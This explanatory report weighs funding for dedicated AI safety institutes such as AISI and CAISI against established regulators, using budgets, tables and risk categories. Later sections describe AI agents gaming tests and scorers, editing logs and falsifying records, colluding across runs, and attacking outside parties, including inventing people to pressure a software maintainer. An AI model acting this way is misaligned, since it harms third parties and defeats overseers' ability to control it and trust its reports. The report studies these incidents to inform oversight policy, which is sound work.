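# Funding for dedicated AI safety research and for established public safety agencies

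## What are the two kinds of body, and why do they compete for money?

Governments and donors who want to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) may do can fund two kinds of organisation. A dedicated AI safety body, which may be a government office, a non-profit or a university group, works mainly to study, test or reduce risks from advanced AI. An established agency is a public body that protected people from harm before advanced AI existed, such as a medicines regulator, a road safety authority or a cyber defence agency. Both now have to deal with AI, and they compete because money and skilled staff are limited. Since 2023 politicians and researchers in the UK and the US have argued over which kind should grow.

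The best-known dedicated body is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It was the first of the AI safety institutes, government offices that usually have technical staff and no power to compel companies. AISI's more than 100 technical staff test leading models before and after release. For example, some might try to break a new model's safeguards while others measure how much it could help someone attack a computer network. AISI recently compared the hacking skills of closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than in most of 2025.

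Its American counterpart, CAISI, opened as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. It is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. The current administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. Its staff sign voluntary agreements with AI developers, test models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, and assess Chinese models. They also write guidance, including a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027. Non-profits such as METR in California run their own evaluations.

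Most work at the established agencies has nothing to do with AI, and where AI does come in, it is usually part of something else, such as a scanner or a braking system. At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviewers read the trial data behind new medicines and medical devices, and inspectors visit the factories that make them. Staff at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, write vehicle safety standards, review drivers' complaints and can order recalls. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has less power over private firms. Its staff publish warnings about software flaws that attackers are using and help victims recover from break-ins.

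### Six functions

The work of protection can be split into six functions. Research produces knowledge about a hazard and how to reduce it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold, similar to a crash test for a car. Rule-making sets what companies must do, and inspection checks whether they do it. Enforcement covers fines, recalls and court cases. Emergency response is the effort to limit harm that has already begun.

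| Function | Dedicated AI safety bodies | Established agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Yes, on AI models in general | Some, mostly on their own sector |
| Evaluation | Yes, of the model | Yes, of the finished product |
| Rule-making | Voluntary guidance only | Yes, where the law gives them the power |
| Inspection | Only with the company's consent | Yes, mainly the sector regulators |
| Enforcement | No | Yes, mainly the sector regulators |
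| Emergency response | Technical advice | Yes, above all in cyber defence and public health |

The gaps in the middle column are a political choice. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) states that the UK's AISI is "not a regulator", will take no responsibility for decisions to release a model and will not certify any system as safe. The EU, by contrast, regulates the development of the most advanced models as well as their use. An agency with a "yes" in the right-hand column may still lack the staff to use its powers on AI.

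### One model in a hospital, a car and a chatbot

General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of task and that companies build into many products in different sectors. Suppose a developer trains such a model and offers it to the public as a chatbot. A software firm also builds it into a hospital tool that summarises patients' notes, and a carmaker uses it for an assistant that takes the driver's spoken instructions. Suppose too that the model has a fault that sometimes makes it lose a fact or an instruction from near the beginning of a very long input. The hospital tool leaves an allergy recorded on page one out of its summary. After two hours, the car's assistant loses the driver's instruction to avoid a flooded road. Late in a long conversation, the chatbot stops following a rule against discussing methods of self-harm.

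Before release, only the developer's staff and any outsiders the developer lets in, who may include government testers, can look for this fault. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to evaluations before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Work at this stage is model-level oversight, which means testing or regulating the model itself, before or apart from any particular use. If the testers catch the fault here, one repair fixes the problem in all three products. But they aren't working with patients, and might well class a lost line in a long document as a minor defect.

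The software firm and the carmaker then test what they have built. A medical devices regulator may review the hospital tool, if the tool legally counts as a device, and a vehicle authority sets standards for the car. Regulating AI where people apply it, under the rules of that sector, is called point-of-use regulation. The medical reviewers know well what harm a missed allergy can cause, but they usually see evidence about one product, with little about how the developer trained the model and nothing about how that model behaves in a car.

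Once the products are in use, a doctor who encounters the fault can report it to the devices regulator and a driver can report it to the vehicle authority, but a chatbot user may have only the company to complain to. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use, but that the government was still examining how chatbots interact with the Online Safety Act, the main British law on harmful online content (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Reports of a single fault could therefore be split between two agencies and a company, and nobody would have an obvious reason to compare them. AISI's staff could probably trace the common cause if they had the reports, but they could not order anyone to withdraw the product.

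Something like the car part of this story has happened. Brundage and Bryson (2016), in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, recall that the Department of Transportation needed NASA's help to investigate reports that Toyota's control systems were causing unintended acceleration. The department had the legal authority but had to go elsewhere in government for the technical expertise.

### How the choice arose

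Brundage and Bryson saw the Toyota case as a sign that the government had too few AI experts and that those it had were scattered across many agencies. Building on the legal scholar Ryan Calo's earlier plan for a robotics commission, they proposed a Federal AI and Robotics Commission to coordinate policy and gather knowledge in one place. They still wanted experts in other agencies, because many of those agencies make decisions that AI affects. They also asked for laws that would let the government hire faster and pay more, and for public money for research on controlling advanced AI safely. They thought both kinds of body needed more money, which leaves the harder question of how to divide it between them.

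The UK government at first relied on established agencies to regulate AI, an approach that *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Taddeo, Floridi and colleagues, 2023) describes as sector-led. Its white paper of 29 March 2023 continued this approach and ruled out a new central regulator, as Computing's *UK aims for 'agile' AI regulation* reported. The government also planned no AI-specific legislation. Regulators would have to apply a set of non-statutory principles within their existing powers, the Law Gazette explained.

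Within weeks, ministers also started a body of the other kind. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks national AI policies, dates the Foundation Model Taskforce to April 2023. It was later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, and became AISI that November, around the time of the AI summit at Bletchley Park. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that AISI kept the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while the science department kept the job of finding uses for AI in public services. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, attributes the change in approach to the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022, which fed worries that rules on how AI is used might not be enough. The study proposes a flexible regulator for the development of the most advanced AI. This would give Britain legally enforceable oversight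 of the models themselves, which AISI cannot provide.

In Washington the argument began on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create a new agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke the licence (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release, and a monitoring agency that could recall products afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both. She asked for rules on particular uses of AI and pointed out that existing regulators had already said they could act in their own fields, so waiting for a new agency might only delay them.

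Two senators found weak points in her position. Chris Coons objected that existing regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the legal powers they needed. Mazie Hirono noted that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and she doubted that rules based on use could distinguish between the two. Hirono's point applies best to the chatbot in the example above. A hospital tool has a fairly definite purpose that a regulator can test it against.

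Senator Michael Bennet then introduced a bill for an agency to oversee AI and digital platforms. Critics convened by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, replied that the government already had plenty of agencies. TechTarget's *U.S. doesn't need a new AI regulator, experts argue* quotes one of them, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who counted 50 independent regulatory bodies and 430 federal departments. His figures show that someone in government has jurisdiction over most uses of AI, but not that those people can examine a model. More usefully, Lee Tiedrich of Duke University suggested that agencies first review their resources and work out what extra capacity they needed.

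Congress did not create the agency, and Altman's own emphasis had changed by May 2025, when he told senators that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). The US instead set up an institute inside NIST, modelled on the British one. According to *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a draft memo by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, a standalone agency would gather expertise and stop problems from slipping between jurisdictions, but it would be slow to set up and hard to staff. An office inside an existing agency would cost less and could use that agency's legal powers. NIST is not a regulator, so placing CAISI there kept costs down but gave it hardly any legal powers to use.

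### The two cases in brief

Supporters of dedicated bodies argue that nobody else does the work these bodies do. In 2023 AI companies ran most evaluations of the most advanced models themselves, and AISI's founding paper noted that governments and other outsiders could not verify the results. Tests that touch on national security also need secret knowledge that only governments hold. The underlying science is unfinished too. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI held in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more powerful systems. Supporters also maintain that the risks are new in kind, so a sector regulator might not know what to look for even with twice the staff.

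Supporters of the established agencies reply that a test result protects no one until somebody acts on it, and that these agencies have the inspectors, the legal powers and the channels through which doctors and drivers already report trouble. In October, Narayan (2026) told a story in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that fits this argument well. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills of the Industrial Revolution, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan went on to praise AISI in the same speech, although AISI lacks inspection and enforcement functions. But the inspectorate was itself a new body, so the story is good evidence that powers and inspectors matter, and weaker evidence that an older agency has to hold them.

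### Who can move the money

Legislatures fund most of the public bodies of both kinds. Regulated industries pay fees to some established agencies, philanthropists support non-profits and university research, and AI companies pay for their own safety teams.

Fees hardly move between the two kinds of body. Drug companies, for example, pay the FDA to review their products, and US law reserves that money for drug review. Philanthropists can move their money more freely, but mainly among dedicated bodies. A US agency needs legal permission to accept a gift, and people would soon doubt the independence of a regulator that relied on donations. A donor who favours the established agencies therefore has to help from outside, by paying for fellowships or research that the agencies can use, or by campaigning for larger budgets. AI companies give the dedicated bodies access to unreleased models, which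 is hard to buy. Under voluntary agreements, the companies can withdraw that access.

Only legislatures, and the ministers and officials who draft their budgets, can shift large sums from one kind of body to the other, and even they find it awkward. In the US Congress, separate subcommittees write the budgets of NIST, the FDA, the vehicle safety agency and the cyber defence agency, so a member who trims CAISI's budget cannot simply move the savings to the FDA. In the UK, the medicines regulator belongs to the health department, while AISI belonged to the science department until the government broke that department up. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced in July that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government.

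CAISI's leadership may be moving the same way. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three of CAISI's senior officials would move to the White House after coordination problems with the Commerce Department, NIST's parent. Being close to a president or prime minister probably helps an institute in budget negotiations. It also makes the institute's funding depend more on one leader's interest in AI, which a medicines regulator with fee income and statutory duties largely avoids.

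## How much money does each kind of body receive?

AISI's budget has followed ministers' interest in AI fairly closely. In October 2025, the UK science department (DSIT, 2025) published research spending plans that gave AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025/26, which began in April, and £60 million for each of the next four years. DSIT described this as enough "to maintain current operations", but it was a 9% cut in cash terms followed by a freeze. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26. DSIT called its figures a guide and kept the freedom to move money between programmes, so AISI's actual spending may differ.

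A year later the government was much more generous. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announced an additional £120 million for AISI, twice its planned yearly budget, but gave no period for the money. Spread over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise AISI's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year. Spent in a single year, it would raise the budget to £180 million, which would then fall back to £60 million, and few good researchers would join on those terms. The Treasury did set a period for at least one other item in the package. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reported £23 million "over three years" for the AI Economics Institute. Until AISI's money has a period too, the £120 million can only be quoted as a total.

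### The October 2026 package

John Healey's first Budget as Chancellor, on 28 October, included the extra money for AISI. In *Budget 2026*, Koopman (2026) put the whole AI package at more than £700 million. About £480 million of that is for protection against rogue AI systems, cyber attacks and disease.

| Item | Amount | Recipient | Kind of body |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | AISI | Dedicated |
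| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | New unit | Dedicated |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | New independent non-profit | Between the two |
| Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65m | Probably public health, animal health and defence science agencies | Established |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | New centre | New body doing established cyber defence work |
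| National Cyber Shield | £60m | £25m to companies through a challenge fund, the rest to national cyber defence | Mixed |
| Cyber security in public services | £24m | Hospitals, schools, local authorities and others | Neither: these are organisations that need protecting |

The two dedicated bodies receive £160 million, a third of the money for protection. Most of the rest will pay for defences that would be useful even against attacks or outbreaks that didn't involve AI. These defences support what policy researchers call societal resilience, the ability of institutions and infrastructure to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its cause.

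Ministers used the package mostly to set up new organisations rather than expand established agencies. The Treasury did not name the recipients of the £65 million for surveillance and countermeasures. The most likely recipients are the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists as members of the same biosecurity initiative. Sector regulators did worse, since none of the sums in the table is for a regulator to examine AI in its own sector. An earlier government gave regulators £10 million for that purpose in 2024. The medicines regulator will, however, work with the new lab on health emergencies and on rules for medicines that AI has designed.

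The AI Biosecurity Lab is hard to classify. Its staff will use advanced AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Some of those threats may come from people who misuse AI, but the lab will also cover natural outbreaks. The lab will use advanced AI more than study it, so it probably falls just outside the category of dedicated bodies. Counting it as dedicated would put the dedicated share at £260 million, more than half of the total. Which kind of body appears to receive most of Britain's spending can therefore depend on how this lab is classified.

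The National Agentic Security Unit may do something that AISI does not. Koopman reported that it will monitor AI agents that operate outside their intended controls and respond to incidents. Even with £40 million, the unit would have to ask a company to switch an agent off if it had no legal powers.

The rest of the package supports British industry and research. Stan listed £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, £60 million for a scheme to buy research and development, £30 million for local partnerships and £18 million for a chip design academy. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) put the total of the items that the Treasury had announced by 24 October at £621 million. The agentic security unit and the money for public services, which were announced on Budget day, bring that to £685 million, slightly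 less than Koopman's total. Describing the package as "£700 million for AI safety" would overstate the safety funding by more than £200 million.

### What CAISI has, and what it has asked for

American budget figures need more care because one programme can have several at once. The president requests a sum. Congress may authorise spending up to a limit in one law, and then it appropriates an amount, usually in another. Only the appropriation gives the agency money to spend. Fiscal years begin in October and are named after the year they end in, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

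Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects. IFP counted half of the loan in each year, for a 2026 total of about $15 million. Officials agreed to the loan before CAISI took on its current, broader mandate, to pay for building evaluation tools and testing models. The loan ends with fiscal 2026, so CAISI's dependable income is closer to $10 million.

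AISI's planned £60 million for 2026/27 is about eight times what Congress appropriated for CAISI, even without the extra £120 million for AISI. The £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted the £120 million into $161 million.

The administration has asked for more money for CAISI in fiscal 2027. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the request as $28.0 million, an increase of $17.0 million over a base of $11.0 million. IFP gives it as $27 million, an increase of $16 million over the same base. The NIST figure is the better one to use because Gates directs NIST's budget office. The choice of starting point matters more than the difference between the two figures. The request is about two and a half times the $11 million base, but less than double the $15 million that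 IFP says CAISI had in 2026.

In mid-June the House and Senate were still working on their versions of NIST's budget. The House figures in Gates and Szakal's slides cover NIST's main accounts and do not list CAISI separately. The $28 million will be available only if Congress appropriates it. When Congress misses its deadline, it usually passes a stopgap law that keeps agencies near the previous year's funding level, which would leave CAISI with roughly what it had in 2026, without the loan.

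### The agencies around CAISI

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, faces a budget cut. The cut looks larger than it is when measured against NIST's 2026 total, because $663 million of that total was earmarks, money that members of Congress direct to particular projects.

| NIST budget, $ million | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |
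| Total without earmarks | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |
| Laboratory programmes, including CAISI | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 175.0 | 175.0 | 0 | 175.0 |

The administration's request would cut NIST's funding by 54% if earmarks are counted and by 28% if they are not. Over half of the 28% cut comes from ending the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which advises small manufacturers. The laboratories would lose $115 million, or 14%. The House would keep the partnership but give the laboratories slightly less than the administration requested. CAISI would therefore grow by $17 million while the laboratories shrank by almost seven times as much. NIST's budget staff list AI among the fields they plan to protect, along with quantum science, biotechnology and cyber security, but CAISI would still have fewer laboratory colleagues to draw on.

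CAISI, which is part of NIST, had a base of $11.0 million in 2026, or 1.3% of NIST's laboratory funding. In its 2027 request, NIST asked for more than that, $13.2 million, for heating, ventilation and lifts.

Congress gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about $2.9 billion for fiscal 2024. For fiscal 2026, the administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by nearly $500 million, which is more than seventeen times CAISI's entire 2027 request. Routine arguments over an established agency's budget can thus involve far more money than any decision about an institute. CAISI is therefore cheap to expand, but closing it would not save enough to make up for a large cut at CISA.

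### How much would a fully equipped CAISI cost?

IFP estimated the staff and funding CAISI would need for the jobs that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives it. The plan's recommendations do not bind agencies. IFP's staff grouped the jobs into four streams of work, then estimated how many people each stream would need and how much those people would cost. They asked members of leading evaluation organisations for advice and checked their estimates against staffing at AISI and similar bodies.

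Their "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year. It would run its main tests on new American and foreign models, checking for dangerous help with weapons, hacking ability, Chinese propaganda and hidden backdoors. It would also write baseline standards and hold meetings twice a year, but would have little capacity to work with the intelligence agencies or to add AI to industry's incident response plans. The "equipped" CAISI, at $84 million, would do everything in the plan, run more tests more often and help set up a centre where banks, utilities and others could share reports of AI-enabled attacks.

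The four streams of work add up to $52 million for the equipped version:

- $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards
- $13.7 million to monitor AI progress and run the evaluations
- $10.2 million to share findings, work on international standards and coordinate with industry
- $3.5 million to bring AI experts into government

IFP priced every employee at about $350,000 a year, which covers a salary of $195,200 (the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington) and related costs. At that price, $52 million pays for roughly 150 people, not counting managers and support staff. IFP added the cost of both groups, plus 10% for overheads. It then added 10% of the resulting sum for contracts and grants and 8% for computing.

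IFP states the assumptions behind its estimate, some of which are weaker than others. It acknowledged that a flat rate overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers, who would be the hardest for CAISI to hire. Tests in which AI agents work on a task for hours also use far more computing power than lists of questions.

An 8% share for computing may therefore be too small. The advice also came partly from people who run evaluations for a living and have reason to think evaluations deserve more money.

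If the US devoted as large a share of its government's budget to CAISI as the UK does to AISI, it would spend roughly $350 million a year, not the $850 million that IFP calculated. This is based on AISI's £66 million in 2025/26, British public spending of around £1.3 trillion a year, and US federal spending of about $7 trillion. IFP probably used a narrower measure of the British budget. Even the lower figure is more than twelve times the 2027 request.

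The $28 million request would slightly more than cover the limited version. IFP noted that the administration prepared the request before Anthropic and OpenAI released the powerful cyber models of spring 2026. If Congress won't provide more, NIST's leaders could move some laboratory money to CAISI, but the laboratories may already face a 14% cut. Other agencies could also pay CAISI to run tests for them. IFP judged that such stopgaps would not fund even the limited version.

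### Philanthropists and companies

Private funding is large compared with CAISI's. In February 2025 Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work then called Open Philanthropy, offered $40 million for technical safety research in one call for proposals. That October the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health research and what it called AI resilience. It didn't say how it would divide the money between the two or when it would spend it. If only 1% went to AI safety, that would be $250 million, about three times the yearly cost of an equipped CAISI, but without a timetable the sum can't be compared with an annual budget.

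Very little of this money can reach a government institute directly. The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress, would create a foundation through which philanthropists and companies could support NIST's work, including CAISI's. IFP favours the bill as a way to fund fellowships and joint projects, but argues that Congress should still pay for CAISI's core work.

AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety research, and they often pledge computing power rather than money. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team less than a year later.

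The new British lab has a similar arrangement. The Cabinet Office announced "up to £300mn" for it, but only £100 million is government money. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Credits are useful to a lab that plans to run advanced models all day, but the lab cannot use them to pay a virologist or buy a sequencing machine. They also probably cost the companies less than their face value, which is based on the prices the companies charge.

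### What the sector regulators spend

The most convenient funding comparison for Britain's established agencies is in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023). Its figures are approximate and date from 2022.

| UK regulator | Annual revenue or spending | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (communications) | £154m | 1,102 |
| Ofgem (gas and electricity) | £142m | 1,187 |
| Civil Aviation Authority | £140m | 1,270 |
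| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | £120m | 1,177 |
| Food Standards Agency | £100m | 2,945 |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation | £90m | 671 |
| Office of Rail and Road | £36m | 336 |

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that if AI becomes part of a country's infrastructure, governing it will take resources on about this scale. It contrasted these yearly sums with the £100 million that the government had committed to AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, as a lump sum over 18 months. Ministers have since turned that lump sum into a regular budget, though the warning was fair at the time. The £100 million works out at about £67 million a year, almost exactly what AISI had in 2025/26. AISI already has more money than the rail regulator had in 2022, and the October money could bring it level with the food regulator.

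The table's figures for the Food Standards Agency work out at £34,000 per employee, which would barely cover their pay, compared with between £100,000 and £140,000 at the other six regulators. The agency's funding and staff figures probably don't cover the same activities. Ofcom's figures are the most out of date, because Parliament made Ofcom responsible for online safety in October 2023, the month the table came out.

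A bigger difficulty is that the money comes from different sources. Airlines, energy suppliers, broadcasters and nuclear operators fund most of their regulators' work through charges and levies, while taxpayers fund AISI. If the Civil Aviation Authority needed ten AI specialists, it might be able to recover the cost from the aviation industry without the Treasury having to cut AISI's funding, although the two bodies could still compete for the same people.

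Most of what a regulator spends also has nothing to do with AI. If one in fifty employees of the medicines regulator worked mainly on AI, that would be about 24 people and £2.4 million of its £120 million annual budget. The £2.4 million would be the figure to compare with AISI's £66 million, though it would still leave out some relevant work. An assessor who spends a week on a scanner that contains AI is protecting patients from faulty AI, but the regulator is likely to record that week as medical device regulation.

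## Are the risks of general-purpose AI new enough to need a new kind of body?

The case for dedicated bodies depends partly on how much of the danger is new, so it helps to divide the risks into three groups. Familiar hazards are faults that an established agency already looks for, in products that now contain AI, such as a medical scanner that misses a disease. Enlarged threats are things people already did to each other, such as breaking into computers or spreading disease, that AI may make easier or more common. New mechanisms are ways of causing harm that did not exist before, such as AI agents that pursue aims nobody gave them or behave differently under test. No agency has as much experience with software that pursues its own aims as with familiar hazards.

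### One example of each

A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, posed a familiar kind of risk. The developer's checks suggested that the tool was accurate, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, according to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the patients it detected were ones whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. A device assessor might need a statistician's help to find that mistake, but wouldn't need a new theory of what can go wrong, because regulators have long asked whether a test works as well on ordinary patients as it did for the company that made it.

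As an example of an enlarged threat, suppose a criminal gang breaks into five hospitals' computers a month, and the national cyber agency has enough staff to help eight hospitals a month recover. The gang then starts using AI to search for weak points and write convincing emails, and breaks into forty a month. The break-ins are much like the earlier ones, and prompt software updates and offline backups would still limit the damage. But the agency can now help only a fifth of the victims. Defenders can use AI too, and may gain more from it than attackers if they can find and fix flaws first. The release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, made this more urgent in spring 2026.

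Biological misuse follows a similar pattern. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, and public health staff can watch for unusual illness, whether or not the person responsible used a chatbot. But screeners would need new knowledge if someone used AI to design a dangerous sequence that they did not recognise.

One new mechanism might be an AI agent deceiving the people it works for. For example, a company tells an agent to get a piece of software through its tests by Friday. The agent can't fix the software, so it changes the tests, then edits the log that would have shown the change. Nobody asked for either step, and there is no criminal to catch. If the agent also behaved better whenever a situation looked like a test, a clean inspection report would be weak evidence that it was safe.

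Inspectors have dealt before with products that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and to limit pollution fully only during them. Because people had written that code, investigators could look for it and for them. An AI model may develop similar behaviour in training without anyone having intended it.

### The case made in 2023

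The best-known argument that general-purpose AI needs its own oversight comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper with 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It covers "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose models, which might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Anderljung and colleagues did not think the models of 2023 had reached that point, but they argued that three problems would make such models hard to regulate when they arrived.

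The *unexpected capabilities problem* is that developers can't fully predict what a model will be able to do. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can appear suddenly (researchers dispute how suddenly). Testers can't try every task, and users find further abilities after release, for example by connecting a model to other software or asking it to reason step by step. A regulator that oversees hospitals and power stations may therefore miss the users who discover these abilities.

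The *deployment safety problem* is that nobody knows how to make a model behave reliably once the public has it. People find ways around safeguards, and the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on facts the developer can't see. The *proliferation problem* is that abilities spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a copy is cheap. Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but users posted it online within a week of its announcement.

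Each problem makes the others worse. If a developer doesn't know about a dangerous ability, its safeguards probably won't cover it, and the model may reach criminals or hostile governments before anyone notices. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that oversight has to begin during development. They thought sector rules were valuable but would miss some of the most severe risks.

Anderljung and colleagues did not extend this to every dangerous model. They thought existing laws and regulators should already cover the deliberate creation of a specialised dangerous model, such as a drug-discovery system that proposed more than 40,000 toxic molecules when researchers set it to look for them. Where existing laws did not cover this, they thought legislators should amend them. They took no view on whether a new or an existing agency should supervise frontier models.

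### Two incidents in July 2026

Three years later, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some of them found a way to leave messages for each other. Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

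The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scoring worked. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI had apparently not built such a check. They divided the work, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents joined the attack even though they had recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and did so on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

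METR's account has limits. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had to rely on AI tools, which were often unreliable, for much of the reading. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, although METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what is noted in the report. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

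AISI had an incident of its own later that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

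| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count for Mythos 5. About a fifth of its runs went wrong, but the conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe the exercise had no permitted solution, but agents also broke the limits in runs where they had what they needed.

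The agents may have thought that the people were part of the game. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI by recreating the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in versions where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar but weaker results. A mistaken belief is therefore at most part of the explanation. The researchers also warned that such invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor.

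Such behaviour still looks rare. Anthropic staff searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly by automated means, for *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). They found four earlier cases in which Claude models had accessed outside systems without permission, and no others as serious. In all four, an evaluation partner's setup error had connected a supposedly closed test to the internet. These figures don't give a useful accident rate, because the model probably had no chance to reach an outside system in most of the transcripts.

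### How well the 2023 argument has held up

The agents' conduct surprised AISI's staff. They were testing the models because they already expected them to be good at hacking. But they had not expected a model to use those skills on strangers, and until then it had not been clear to them that a model needed to be told not to. A list of what a model can do would not have predicted either incident. Anderljung and colleagues wrote mainly about unexpected abilities, although they also warned that a model might act differently in testing and in use.

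The incidents are weak evidence on whether developers can make released models safe, because AISI had turned off the public versions' filters. They are better evidence that harm can begin before release. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Point-of-use regulation covers AI in products such as cars or hospital tools, so it had nothing to apply to here. This is probably the strongest evidence so far for model-level oversight.

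The 2023 paper now seems to have underestimated how quickly abilities spread. It reported that rivals usually matched a new result within one to two years, but in AISI's recent comparison of hacking skills, open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones. This supports both sides of the argument. It makes dangerous abilities more urgent to detect, but holding back a closed model may delay their spread by only about half a year, after which people will have to rely on other defences.

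### The case for tools that already exist

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2023 that many of AI's risks come from how a system works in its setting and have little to do with the underlying model's abilities. The sepsis tool fits this argument well. The institute's examples of government use included decisions on welfare benefits and facial recognition searches by police. Regulators of medicines, food, finance and transport already try to make sure that products work as intended and that their risks are in proportion to their benefits.

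Some of the older tools could suit the new mechanisms. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises individual firms and also works to keep the whole financial system stable, and a single faulty model inside hundreds of products would call for a similar approach. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has legal authority over safety and security at nuclear sites. A regulator with comparable authority over AI laboratories could have examined OpenAI's prototype without waiting for a product.

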